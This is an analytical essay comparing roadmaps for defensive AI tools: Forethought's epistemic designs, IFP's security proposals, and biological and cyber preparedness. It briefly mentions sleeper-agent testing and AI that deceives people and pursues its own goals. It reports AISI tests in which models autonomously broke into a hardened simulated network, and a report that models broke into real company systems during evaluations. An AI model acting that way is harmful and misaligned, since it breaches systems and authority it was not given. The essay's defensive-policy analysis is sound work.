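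- **Turbocharged economy.** AI agents speed up industry and research first, while many people lose their jobs. Society learns by trial and error how to handle agents of roughly human ability, so legal and technical rules for them matter more, and so does keeping a healthy balance of power.
- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate before it can do large tasks independently. Ambitious cooperation becomes more realistic, provided the systems inform people instead of manipulating them.

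So the best tools to build first depend on which path the world is on. This conditional answer is closer to a build order than anything in the March memo. Forethought adds that people may be able to influence the path. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and thinks it might generally be good for epistemic changes to come early, so it sees a case for speeding them up. It also thinks people working today have an advantage with the early changes, because nobody can go back and improve them later, whereas more people will be paying attention when the later changes come and may have a great deal of AI labour to help.

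Forethought makes three points in reply to the objection that superintelligence matters most and everyone should prepare for it directly: today's systems already seem close to the kind that could power important changes, technology rarely advances in large jumps, and people can take up a new tool quickly once it is good enough. These points make it likely that something big will change before superintelligence arrives, but not that judgement will improve first, and businesses have obvious reasons to pay for the turbocharged economy. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than in its tentative answers about it.

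### The design sketches

A week after that essay, Forethought published designs for five tools of collective epistemics. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) followed in February with an overview of nineteen technologies in five loose clusters:

- Collective epistemics is about knowing whom and what to trust.
- "Angels-on-the-shoulder" are personal decision aids, such as a program that warns users when they are about to do something they may regret.
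- Strategic awareness includes forecasts on demand, scenario planning, and automated analysis of public information about the state of the world.
- Coordination technology helps groups find common ground, bargain, and meet people they ought to know.
- Assurance and privacy technology lets people rely on an agreement without disclosing their secrets to everyone.

The line between the last two clusters varies. The forum version of the overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, includes assurance in "defense-favoured coordination tech".

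Automated negotiation shows why coordination needs assurance. Suppose two AI companies would each delay a release by three months if the other did the same, but neither will admit it for fear of looking weak. Each could tell a neutral AI mediator its position, and the mediator would propose the delay only if both would accept it. Otherwise, neither would learn what the other had offered. This works only if both companies trust the mediator to keep their positions confidential, and even then a company might exaggerate its reluctance in the hope of getting better terms.

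The sketches put more emphasis on reasoning and coordination than the memo did. None of the nineteen is a tool against one particular danger, although such tools made up a third of the memo's examples. Taken with the December essay, the sketches suggest that Forethought leaned towards reasoning and coordination, but they are not a ranking and don't show that it now placed automated safety research lower. The series was meant to help people picture unfamiliar tools and to encourage builders to make them, and most people can already picture a pathogen monitor. The memo had also argued that there may be more room to deliberately speed up applications that are harder to envision.

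Some of the sketches are also only indirectly connected to preventing a catastrophe. For example, a recommender that shows people content they will still value a year later might make a legislator slightly wiser. Finnveden's plan to win over AI companies and governments is a more direct way to influence the decisions that matter most.

### How three of the designs would work

A **rhetoric highlighting** tool would underline misleading passages while someone reads. In Forethought's design, the software first splits the text into claims, including implied ones. It then fetches the relevant passages from works the writer cites, along with other background. Trained classifiers check for faults such as selective quotation or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Finally, the software rates how serious each fault is and selects which ones to show. This selection matters because people would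 soon switch off a tool that underlined every loaded adjective.

Checking everything a person reads could also be expensive. Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, and that the software makes five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens per call. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers charge by the token.) That comes to three million tokens for an hour's reading. Forethought estimates that this would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at late-2025 prices, but notes that five long calls per sentence is probably excessive.

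Checking a post costs much less per reader when many readers share the result. Forethought guesses that in the internet-wide version of Community Notes, which Buterin had suggested in 2023, assessing a tweet-length post would cost between one and ten cents. With ten thousand readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent each. A rhetoric highlighter therefore makes more sense for a newspaper checking an article before publication than for a reader checking everything alone. One of Forethought's suggested first products is a plugin that warns writers about ambiguous phrases and claims that readers are likely to misread.

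**Reliability tracking.** A reader who sees a pundit predict a recession might want to know how the pundit's earlier predictions turned out. Reliability-tracking software would sample the pundit's public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the pundit did. The reader would see a separate rating for each type and could look up how the software had reached it. In 2025, Forethought thought this was more or less feasible, at a cost of between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person assessed.

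Vague statements are hard to rate, and Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible reading and take a weighted average. Pundits might protect their ratings by saying only boring things or deleting old mistakes, so the software would track both. Controversial subjects seem harder, and Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust or marking claims as controversial. But if users choose their own sources, two readers could see opposite ratings for the same politician, and the tool would give them less common ground when they most need it. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings, and some may sue.

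**Provenance tracing** is the most ambitious of the three. The software would break documents into single claims, follow each claim back through its citations, and estimate connections that the writers left out. It would then score the sources at each step, checking for conflicts of interest and for groups of authors who mostly cite each other. For example, if three newspapers reported the same figure for job losses, the tracer could show that all three took it from one company's press release, so that a reader wouldn't count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Forethought hopes that other applications would build on this software, but a mistake in its scoring would then spread to all of them.

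Forethought expects social obstacles to outlast technical ones for several of these tools. In a later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it predicts that as AI automates research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly, and building will eventually stop being the hard part. If so, an early prototype is more useful for learning what people will trust and use than as software. Of the memo's four methods, scaffolding would become less important, while computing power and adoption would become more important.

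### The 2025 fellowship

The clearest attempt to get such tools built came from the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), an incubator for new organisations. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Fellows would explore possible applications, write roadmaps and build prototypes, with advice from experts and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end they would present their work to possible funders, including FLF, which was willing to keep supporting some of them or help them start an organisation. In its job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, FLF invited applications from anywhere in the world and from people early in their careers.

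FLF asked for tools for coordination and epistemics, the first two of Forethought's groups, but not for risk-targeted tools. It gave a similar reason to Forethought's, that leaders may misunderstand a fast-changing situation or fail to act together, whether AI advances gradually or suddenly. FLF's announcement doesn't cite the March memo, so the fellowship is evidence that another organisation shared the priority, but not that FLF got it from the memo. The announcement also doesn't say how many fellows FLF would take, so we can't work out its planned spending from the stipends. Each stipend was enough to try out an idea but not to run a service for long.

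By February 2026, a commenter on Forethought's newsletter who appears to speak for FLF had written that several projects from the 2025 group were continuing after the summer, in several cases with FLF's support. FLF was considering more fellowships but had not decided. In the terms used for the other roadmaps, several projects had reached at least the funded stage. The commenter didn't name them or mention any users, and the comment is too early to show which still exist in late 2026. When another reader asked for a concrete project on scenario planning, the answer was Deep Future, but it didn't include how many people used it.

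The reader who had asked about further fellowships also raised the problem that even a perfectly fair model might seem left-leaning to half the public and right-leaning to the other half, which a better prototype might not solve. Forethought has proposed tests for bias, such as swapping the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question to see whether the model's answer changes. The person replying for FLF thought such tests would help, but the reader wanted a separate model for all these projects, with all its training data open to inspection. Training one would cost far more than a summer of stipends, and people who distrust its makers might still not believe it.

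## The Institute for Progress: build what markets will not supply in time

The Institute for Progress (IFP) starts with what companies are likely to leave undone, whereas Forethought and FLF look for tools that would help with almost any danger. In its January 2026 call for proposals, IFP describes *The Launch Sequence* as sixteen answers to the question of what America needs for a future with advanced AI but nobody will build fast enough by default.

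IFP gives two reasons why a useful tool might come late. It may be a public good, such as a safer version of a free code library that thousands of companies use but each would rather someone else paid for. Or it may need a large investment before anyone knows whether it will work. In the collection's foreword, IFP also requires that a project can be finished or fully set up by 2030 and that rapid progress in AI makes it particularly important.

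This test determines which projects get onto the list but doesn't rank them. It would exclude even the most important defence if a company were about to sell it. Applying the test strictly also requires estimating when each tool would arrive without help. The two proposals described in detail below argue that the market will fall short, but neither includes such an estimate.

### Why IFP cares about the order of inventions

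IFP argues that progress in AI depends heavily on its starting conditions. Programming suits AI because data is easy to get and results are easy to check and deploy, whereas new data in particle physics comes slowly from expensive accelerators. People can change some of these conditions, for instance by releasing scientific data that sits unused on government hard drives. IFP thinks well-aimed changes could speed up a defence enough that it arrives before the matching attack.

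IFP's precedents are all American. The government restricted nuclear research from 1942, and nuclear weapons then spread more slowly than most experts expected. The Human Genome Project put gene sequences in the public domain, which helped prevent broad patents on them. Operation Warp Speed produced a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. But the government ran each of these efforts or paid for much of it, while private companies are making the main investments in AI. IFP concedes that almost any of its proposals is small compared with those investments.

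IFP addresses most of its proposals to Washington because it believes no other strong democracy could take over if the United States lost its lead. It supports export controls on advanced AI but says they can't preserve the lead forever, so America should use the time to build defences. Buterin, by contrast, objects to limits on who may use AI.

### Different advice for different dangers

IFP thinks speeding up defensive tools may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can adopt AI quickly. In parts of biosecurity, where an engineered virus could outpace defences, it also recommends restricting access. It wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen the sequences customers order and verify who the customers are, though none of its seven security proposals would build a screening system. Its support for restrictions is a notable concession, because IFP also criticises AI safety researchers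 for instinctively favouring restriction and neglecting defences for a world where dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

IFP advises preparing now for formal verification of critical software and acting when costs fall. Until then, it would measure what AI can do and arrange the policies and relationships needed for rapid deployment.

The advice relies on what IFP calls an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first evidence of a new capability and its wide availability. For example, if a developer found that an early version of a model could help make biological weapons, the government could start stockpiling protective equipment and expand wastewater monitoring. This works only if the developer shares the evidence and the preparations take less time than the buffer. Three months' notice would be of little use if a factory needed a year to increase its output of masks.

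IFP doesn't name a price or a level of AI performance at which mass verification should begin, so an agency could use its advice to justify waiting indefinitely. IFP does want some groundwork done early, and in its 2026 call it asks for benchmarks and practice environments that would train AI to verify complex systems. Buterin, a prominent defender, expressed worries about unverified code in October 2026, which suggests he thinks the waiting should end.

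### The seven security proposals

The original collection has nine science proposals and seven security proposals. The last column of the table gives IFP's January 2026 update on each.

| Proposal | Author | What it would do | IFP's news of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Simon Grimm | Sequence samples from travellers and patients to find new pathogens | Grimm is working on sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory |
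| Operation Patchlight | Miles Brundage | Use advanced AI to give cyber defenders an advantage | None |
| The Great Refactor | Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry | Translate open-source code into a safer language | Bradley has grants to explore founding a nonprofit |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Sella Nevo | Protect American AI from attack by foreign states | Nevo is working on this at RAND, a research institute |
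| Preventing AI Sleeper Agents | Evan Miyazono | Test American models through a Defense Department programme of mock attack and defence | None |
| The Infinity Project | Patrick Shafto | Use AI and mathematics to verify critical processes | Shafto is building mathematical tools at DARPA, the US defence research agency |
| Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification | Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple | Build checks into AI hardware that limit misuse and preserve privacy | None |

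Six of the seven concern software, AI models or the hardware they run on. The mix of topics partly reflects which authors IFP invited, so it doesn't establish that IFP ranks computer security above biosecurity.

### The Great Refactor

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Bradley and Sastry, is a plan to remove memory errors from open-source code. Bradley and Sastry estimate that these errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in code written in C and C++, two older programming languages that let programmers manage a computer's memory directly. For example, a program might release a stretch of memory but later use it again by mistake. If an attacker has filled that memory with other data in the meantime, they may be able to take over the program. Rust, a newer language, has strict rules about memory, and its compiler (the software that turns source code into a working program) normally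 rejects such a mistake before the program runs.

Security engineers have long wanted to replace this code, but converting even a moderately sized program to Rust used to take experts several person-years. By 2025, Bradley and Sastry thought AI translated code so well that human review had become the slower step.

The proposed nonprofit would run for a limited time with a staff of tens. It would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation. AI would rewrite each library in Rust. Automated checks and then human experts would compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. The staff would also help maintainers switch to the new version, since it protects users only if it is adopted.

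The goal is to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for about $100 million. The federal government would pay $50–75 million of this over five years, and technology companies would contribute perhaps 30–40% of the total. Five years from the proposal's publication ends in August 2030, which is after the deadline.

Bradley and Sastry expect the work to save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each such incident costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. On these figures the average vulnerability costs $27,000, so saving $2 billion would require the code to contain about 74,000 memory flaws. If attackers exploited only 0.1% of them, the savings would fall to around $580 million, still far more than the work would cost. The estimate also assumes that people install the new code.

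IFP acknowledges that installation is one of the main risks. Operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software because they are afraid of disrupting a stable system. Some maintainers don't know Rust well enough to look after a translated library. Tests may also miss differences between the old and new versions, and attackers may turn to other methods, such as tricking employees. So even in cybersecurity, where IFP expects defenders to move quickly, the delay between building a defence and using it could be long.

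Bradley and Sastry would spend little on elaborate software around the models, whereas Forethought thinks such scaffolding can be worth building for a crucial period. Bradley and Sastry expect general improvements in AI to solve much of the translation problem anyway. Companies also have reasons to rewrite their own code. Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft engineer who wanted to remove every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030. But the libraries Bradley and Sastry have in mind often belong to a handful of volunteers.

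### Metagenomic pathogen detection

PCR, the usual laboratory test for an infection, uses probes that bind only to the genome of a pathogen someone has chosen in advance, so it often misses new ones. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm wants the United States to use metagenomic sequencing as well as PCR. Metagenomic sequencing breaks all the genetic material in a sample into short fragments and reads them, whatever organism they came from.

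Grimm gives an example of how AI would help. Sequencing wastewater from aircraft produces billions of fragments a day. A model trained on months of earlier data picks out a few hundred unusual ones. Another model predicts the shapes of the proteins they encode, and an AI agent investigates further and dismisses most of them as harmless. One fragment doesn't match any known pathogen, but its protein closely resembles the one that influenza viruses use to infect cells, so the agent passes it to a person for urgent review.

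The system would cost up to $100 million a year. Grimm allocates $80 million to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, for three kinds of monitoring:

- $44 million for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports, which should detect a new respiratory pathogen before it has infected 0.015% of air travellers, or 15 in every 100,000.
- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, which covers a different set of pathogens and should detect one before it has infected 0.04% of travellers.
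- $26 million for sequencing respiratory samples that have tested negative for known pathogens.

He doesn't itemise the rest, though he also wants the Defense Department to fund better software to analyse the data. He allows two to three years to expand the sequencing and two to four years to develop the analysis. Swabs should yield data within a day and wastewater within two, and the CDC would publish the data within another day.

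Publishing the data is central to the case for public funding. The government built weather radars and shared the data, and private companies and researchers then made better forecasting tools than the government could have made alone. Grimm expects the same to happen with sequencing data, which companies have little commercial reason to produce and share on a large scale.

The detection thresholds come from simulations, so a working network might do worse. Grimm also gives no false-alarm rate, and officials may start to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. A warning doesn't stop an outbreak by itself, though it could prompt people to put on masks within days. A vaccine would take much longer, which is why IFP also wants protective equipment ready.

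### The wider call of 2026

In January 2026 IFP added "adapting institutions" to its original aims of science and security. Three of the fields under this heading overlap with the concerns of Forethought and Buterin:

- Epistemic integrity includes internet-wide Community Notes, tools that trace where information came from, and credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. IFP warns against giving any person, company or interest group the power to decide what is true.
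- Coordination includes AI agents that negotiate for individuals, help scattered people form coalitions, and settle disputes through neutral mediators.
- Human agency is about keeping people influential when institutions no longer need them as workers or soldiers. IFP isn't sure which projects would help, so it asks for an especially strong argument that markets and other institutions won't supply them in time.

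The new heading shows that IFP thinks tools for judgement and coordination can pass its test, but IFP doesn't rank them against cybersecurity or biosecurity. Its security list grew too, with requests for germ-killing ultraviolet light, virus-blocking nasal sprays, and a clearinghouse where DNA companies and AI providers could pool faint signs of a planned biological attack.

New funding may also explain the wider scope. The original proposals were mainly for the US government, but by 2026 philanthropists were asking IFP for ideas, and it began to accept projects that needed only private funding. It named the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment as one of the new sources of funding. Zaremba, who described the foundation's resilience priorities, sits on IFP's advisory panel, so agreement between the IFP and OpenAI Foundation roadmaps is weaker evidence than agreement between independent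 roadmaps would be.

By 2 September 2026 IFP had published only one plan since the call, a science project on getting precision medicines to the right part of the body. IFP expects a plan to take 8 to 14 weeks once a pitch is accepted, so a plan on institutions could have been published by then if its pitch had been accepted early. IFP may have received few good pitches, or the plans may have been unfinished.

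IFP's staff gave coordination more prominence in August 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes technologies for verifying agreements between parties who distrust each other and technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI. The recommendations are meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. The accompanying IFP report proposes thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from that research to spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

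This ties defensive tools to a possible slowdown, which differs from the 2025 foreword, where IFP gave the calls for a pause after GPT-4 as an example of ignoring the harm from stalled progress. However, Fist and Khan aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm.

### What became of the proposals

Of IFP's proposals, Caleb Watney's science proposal for X-Labs has the best outside confirmation of follow-through. X-Labs would be independent research organisations with funding for whole teams instead of small grants to individual professors. In January 2026 IFP claimed that the proposal had inspired a bipartisan bill and a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. In May NSF announced $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years. It credited the ideas of "think tanks", among others, but didn't name IFP.

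The shared name makes some influence on NSF's programme likely, but the idea predates *The Launch Sequence*. In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney had already called for 20 labs by 2026, each with $10–50 million a year from NSF and two other federal funders. That would total $200 million to $1 billion a year, whereas NSF's commitment averages $150 million. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, the agency still hadn't written its first-phase selection criteria when researchers were preparing proposals for a July deadline. In late November NSF listed no awards but five topics, including quantum systems and scientific instruments, none of which it presents as a defence against catastrophe.

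The other claims come from IFP, which reported that a philanthropic fund would buy companies' drug-approval documents, as *Biotech's Lost Archive* had suggested. It also reported that someone was drafting a bill based on *The Replication Engine*, a plan for automatically rechecking scientific studies. Both are science projects, and drafting a bill is only an early step toward a working tool.

For security, much of IFP's evidence of influence is that authors were continuing their work. This is weak evidence in Grimm's case, because he already worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory when he wrote his proposal. In *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, he had also already urged the CDC to adopt the method. His research may make a national network easier to build, but the network needs federal money that his employer can't supply.

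The Great Refactor had moved further. Bradley had obtained grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore whether to found the nonprofit, though the project itself was not yet funded. Early in 2026, IEEE Spectrum's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* listed raising the $100 million among the remaining challenges. It also put the limit of reliable AI translation, with human oversight, at programs of about 5,000 lines. The project's target is equivalent to 20,000 programs of that size. If the nonprofit opened with full funding in January 2027, it would need to secure about 90,000 lines a day for the remaining three years.

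## The case for starting with the nearest threats: biological and cyber attack

IFP asks whether anyone else will build a defence in time, while the OpenAI Foundation looks first at how close the danger is. Zaremba writes that the foundation's four areas of AI resilience "sit at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact". He doesn't develop the argument much further, but security researchers have added enough to make a strong case for starting with defences against biological and cyber attack.

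If a biological or cyber attack is close, there may be no time for tools that work by first making people wiser. Builders can also tell more easily whether they are succeeding when the threat is specific. A team working on outbreak detection can count the days between taking a sample and raising an alarm, whereas the quality of a treaty is much harder to measure. Defences against these threats are useful immediately because hospitals already deal with outbreaks and with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. They also need little political agreement, since clean air protects people whatever they think about AI.

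SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens and separately tests AI models for biological risk. Its paper *Building a three day early warning* adds that the world will soon need defences that don't depend on any single company's safeguards. A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but that doesn't stop another developer's model from answering them.

### The foundation's four areas

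Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, recalls that its early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He models the rest on how societies learned to live with fire and electricity. After Thomas Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing bodies and a national code gradually made it safe. Zaremba thinks AI needs similar layers of protection, but within years instead of decades.

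The comparison is a good argument for building many modest defences. But, like Buterin's examples from environmental history, it involves harm that people could learn from as it happened. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone could learn from it, so the builders of biological defences can't rely on the trial and error that produced the circuit breaker.

In biology, the foundation prioritises defences that work against any pathogen. It wants to make expertise, equipment and materials harder for attackers to obtain, to detect outbreaks sooner, and to improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. In cybersecurity, it is helping organisations with few resources and preparing for new security problems that artificial general intelligence may bring. Its work on model safety covers independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking that models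 in use are safe, and alignment research. Its fourth area is AI's impact on young people, starting with independent research into their relationships, learning and development.

Zaremba's reason for choosing the areas fits biology and cybersecurity best. Some of the model-safety risks he describes, such as systems that deceive people and pursue their own goals, become more serious as AI approaches and passes human ability, so part of that danger is further off. AI is already affecting young people, but those effects are not the kind of catastrophe that most of the roadmaps address, and work on them would first produce evidence, not a defensive tool.

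On 24 March, Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, named three initial areas in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026): children and youth, biosecurity, and model safety. His reason was similar to Zaremba's, that concerns in these areas were "already apparent" and early work could make a real difference. Cybersecurity was not on the list until Zaremba added it a few months later, without explaining why.

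A likely reason is that in April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network. If this prompted the change, the foundation responded sensibly to new evidence, but the case also shows that a funder who chooses dangers by how near they look may recognise a threat only once the attack tools work. IFP had published its cybersecurity proposals in August 2025, eight months before the AISI report.

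### How near the cyber threat is

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two Astra models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on individual machines. The institute deliberately left no route for an attacker to find. The models started with network access but no login details for the Windows systems, and had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section. They had no instructions beyond this goal,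 so they formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

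Several conditions made the attack easier than usual. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the systems had no updates from September 2026 or later. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

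Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

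This is strong evidence that capable attackers are close, but it helps much less in deciding which defence to build. Nobody gave the same models to a defender, so we don't know whether defending models would have closed the routes into the network before the attacking models found them.

AI's cyber capabilities are also growing worryingly fast. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, cites a UK government assessment that these capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. That is eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little less than threefold before. The paper estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that most assessments suggest China either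 already has comparable capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

American defenders may therefore have only months in which their models are better than foreign attackers'. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes a White House strategy to use this lead, in which companies and agencies would fix as many software flaws as possible with the best models before adversaries obtained similar models. It says the White House then abruptly reversed course. Some attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post reported in December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

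### How near the biological threat is

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. SecureBio reports that frontier models now score higher in its evaluations than every human expert it has tested, even in the expert's own field. But making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested whether AI help improved novices' performance in a laboratory. It found no significant difference on the main outcome among 153 participants. This is only partly reassuring, because a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A trial of novices also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack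 only a good idea.

There are signs that specialised AI can help people with expertise. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models helped design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and skilled researchers made them, so the result is a long way from a pandemic. But fairly small models can do this kind of work if they have good biological data, so safeguards on the largest general-purpose models wouldn't cover it.

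SecureBio expects AI misuse in biology to follow the same course as in cybersecurity. Within about a year, AI went from helping cybercriminals who directed every step to carrying out large attacks with little human help. Then, in one month, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during evaluations. SecureBio notes that models' scores on cyber and biological tasks rise together, so dangerous biological uses could also arrive quickly.

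This reasoning overlooks a difference between the two threats. A capable enough model can carry out a cyber attack alone, because the attack happens entirely on computers, but a biological attack also requires laboratory work, where the novices in the trial got no clear benefit from AI. On current evidence, cyber attack is the nearer threat, and the case for starting on biology now depends more on the possible death toll and on how long the defences take to put in place.

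### Why the first steps differ

A more distant threat can need work sooner than a near one if its defence takes longer to build. If dangerous hacking tools will be widespread in six months and a repair programme takes four months, the programme can wait two months. If a comparable biological danger is three years away but fitting air filters in public buildings takes four years, that work is already a year late.

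Of the two threats, cyber attack is the easier to defend against quickly. An AI system can search code for a flaw, write a patch and test it without waiting for anything to be manufactured or delivered, and a good patch costs almost nothing to copy. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which is hard for a hospital or power station that has to keep running. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding flaws faster gives attackers more opportunities if the people running the software can't fix them.

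Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's memo is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank that coined the term "differential access" in 2025 for shaping who can use AI's hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected defenders access to powerful models, but IAPS authors writing in Lawfare argue that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give the US government three numbered tasks:

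1. Negotiate access to strong models for federal agencies, their contractors and the operators of critical infrastructure.
2. Use AI to find and fix flaws in the government's own software, which the companies' programmes don't cover.
3. Develop standards and systems for automated defence, including AI that attacks an organisation's own network to find weak points and AI that suggests other precautions when patching isn't possible.

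They don't call this a ranking, but the second and third tasks would be much easier with the access secured in the first. They also want cheaper models included, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A defender with thousands of machines to check can't afford to use the best model for every job. They compare doing so to shooting down inexpensive drones with missiles that cost millions.

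The NCSC offers more basic advice, most of which doesn't involve AI. It tells organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, retire old ones they can't patch or monitor, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups. Haigh concedes that none of this is new, and says the necessary tools already exist. If so, many organisations would gain more at first from installing existing defences than from any new tool a roadmap could include.

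In biology, the slow steps are physical. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that progress depends partly on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public trust. With a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio aims within a year to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. AI already helps analyse suspicious sequences, but SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from integration and operations, such as quicker transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computing power. It can already process more than 80 samples a week but has worked well below that capacity because supplies are expensive.

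If infections double every three days, raising the alarm eleven days earlier means raising it when about a thirteenth as many people have caught the disease. SecureBio can easily check whether it meets the three-day target, but it's harder to check whether officials would act on the warning.

| Defence | What AI can speed up | What is likely to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Finding flaws, writing and testing patches | Installing patches on systems that can't stop |
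| Screening of DNA orders | Recognising dangerous sequences | Getting every supplier to screen |
| Outbreak detection | Picking out unusual sequences | Collecting, transporting and preparing samples |
| Vaccines and drugs | Reviewing evidence, choosing promising research | Clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery |
| Masks and air cleaning | Design and planning | Manufacturing, stockpiling and installation |

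Some of this is already happening. The groups SecureDNA and Fourth Eon are using OpenAI's biology model to screen DNA, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that in October 2026 the UK announced a government-funded laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

People who agree that biology is urgent still disagree about where to begin. Hindustan Times reports that RAND thinks no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon. RAND recommends combining several measures, which are restricting access, screening orders for a weapon's ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Most of these are meant to stop an attacker before an outbreak begins, whereas SecureBio's monitoring helps only after one has begun.

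Coefficient Giving funded SecureBio's earlier monitoring work, but its *Request for proposals biosecurity* puts metagenomic detection and germ-killing ultraviolet light outside its current priorities. Coefficient Giving may still fund them, but it expects such applications to be less likely to succeed. Both technologies would fit easily within the foundation's biological programme.

These sources are also less independent of one another than they look. The foundation funds SecureBio, although the grant pays only for detection and SecureBio's AI evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets. Sella Nevo, who says the window for building preventive infrastructure "is open now", directs RAND's centre on AI and security and also wrote one of IFP's security proposals.

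### What a list of known threats leaves out

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that tackling dangers one at a time could create a false impression of safety while AI disrupts the whole security order. They give the example of code-breaking, where a team of experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea, while AI could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. An attack could therefore be one that no list of threats includes, so they want the US to use AI to run its own large-scale search for new dangers.

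This warning is fair, but it comes with few alternatives to build. Generous and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to work on specific threats, and admit that they haven't found a satisfactory answer to small groups gaining the power to do great harm. Some of the foundation's preferred tools, such as air filters and metagenomic sequencing, also work against unknown pathogens.

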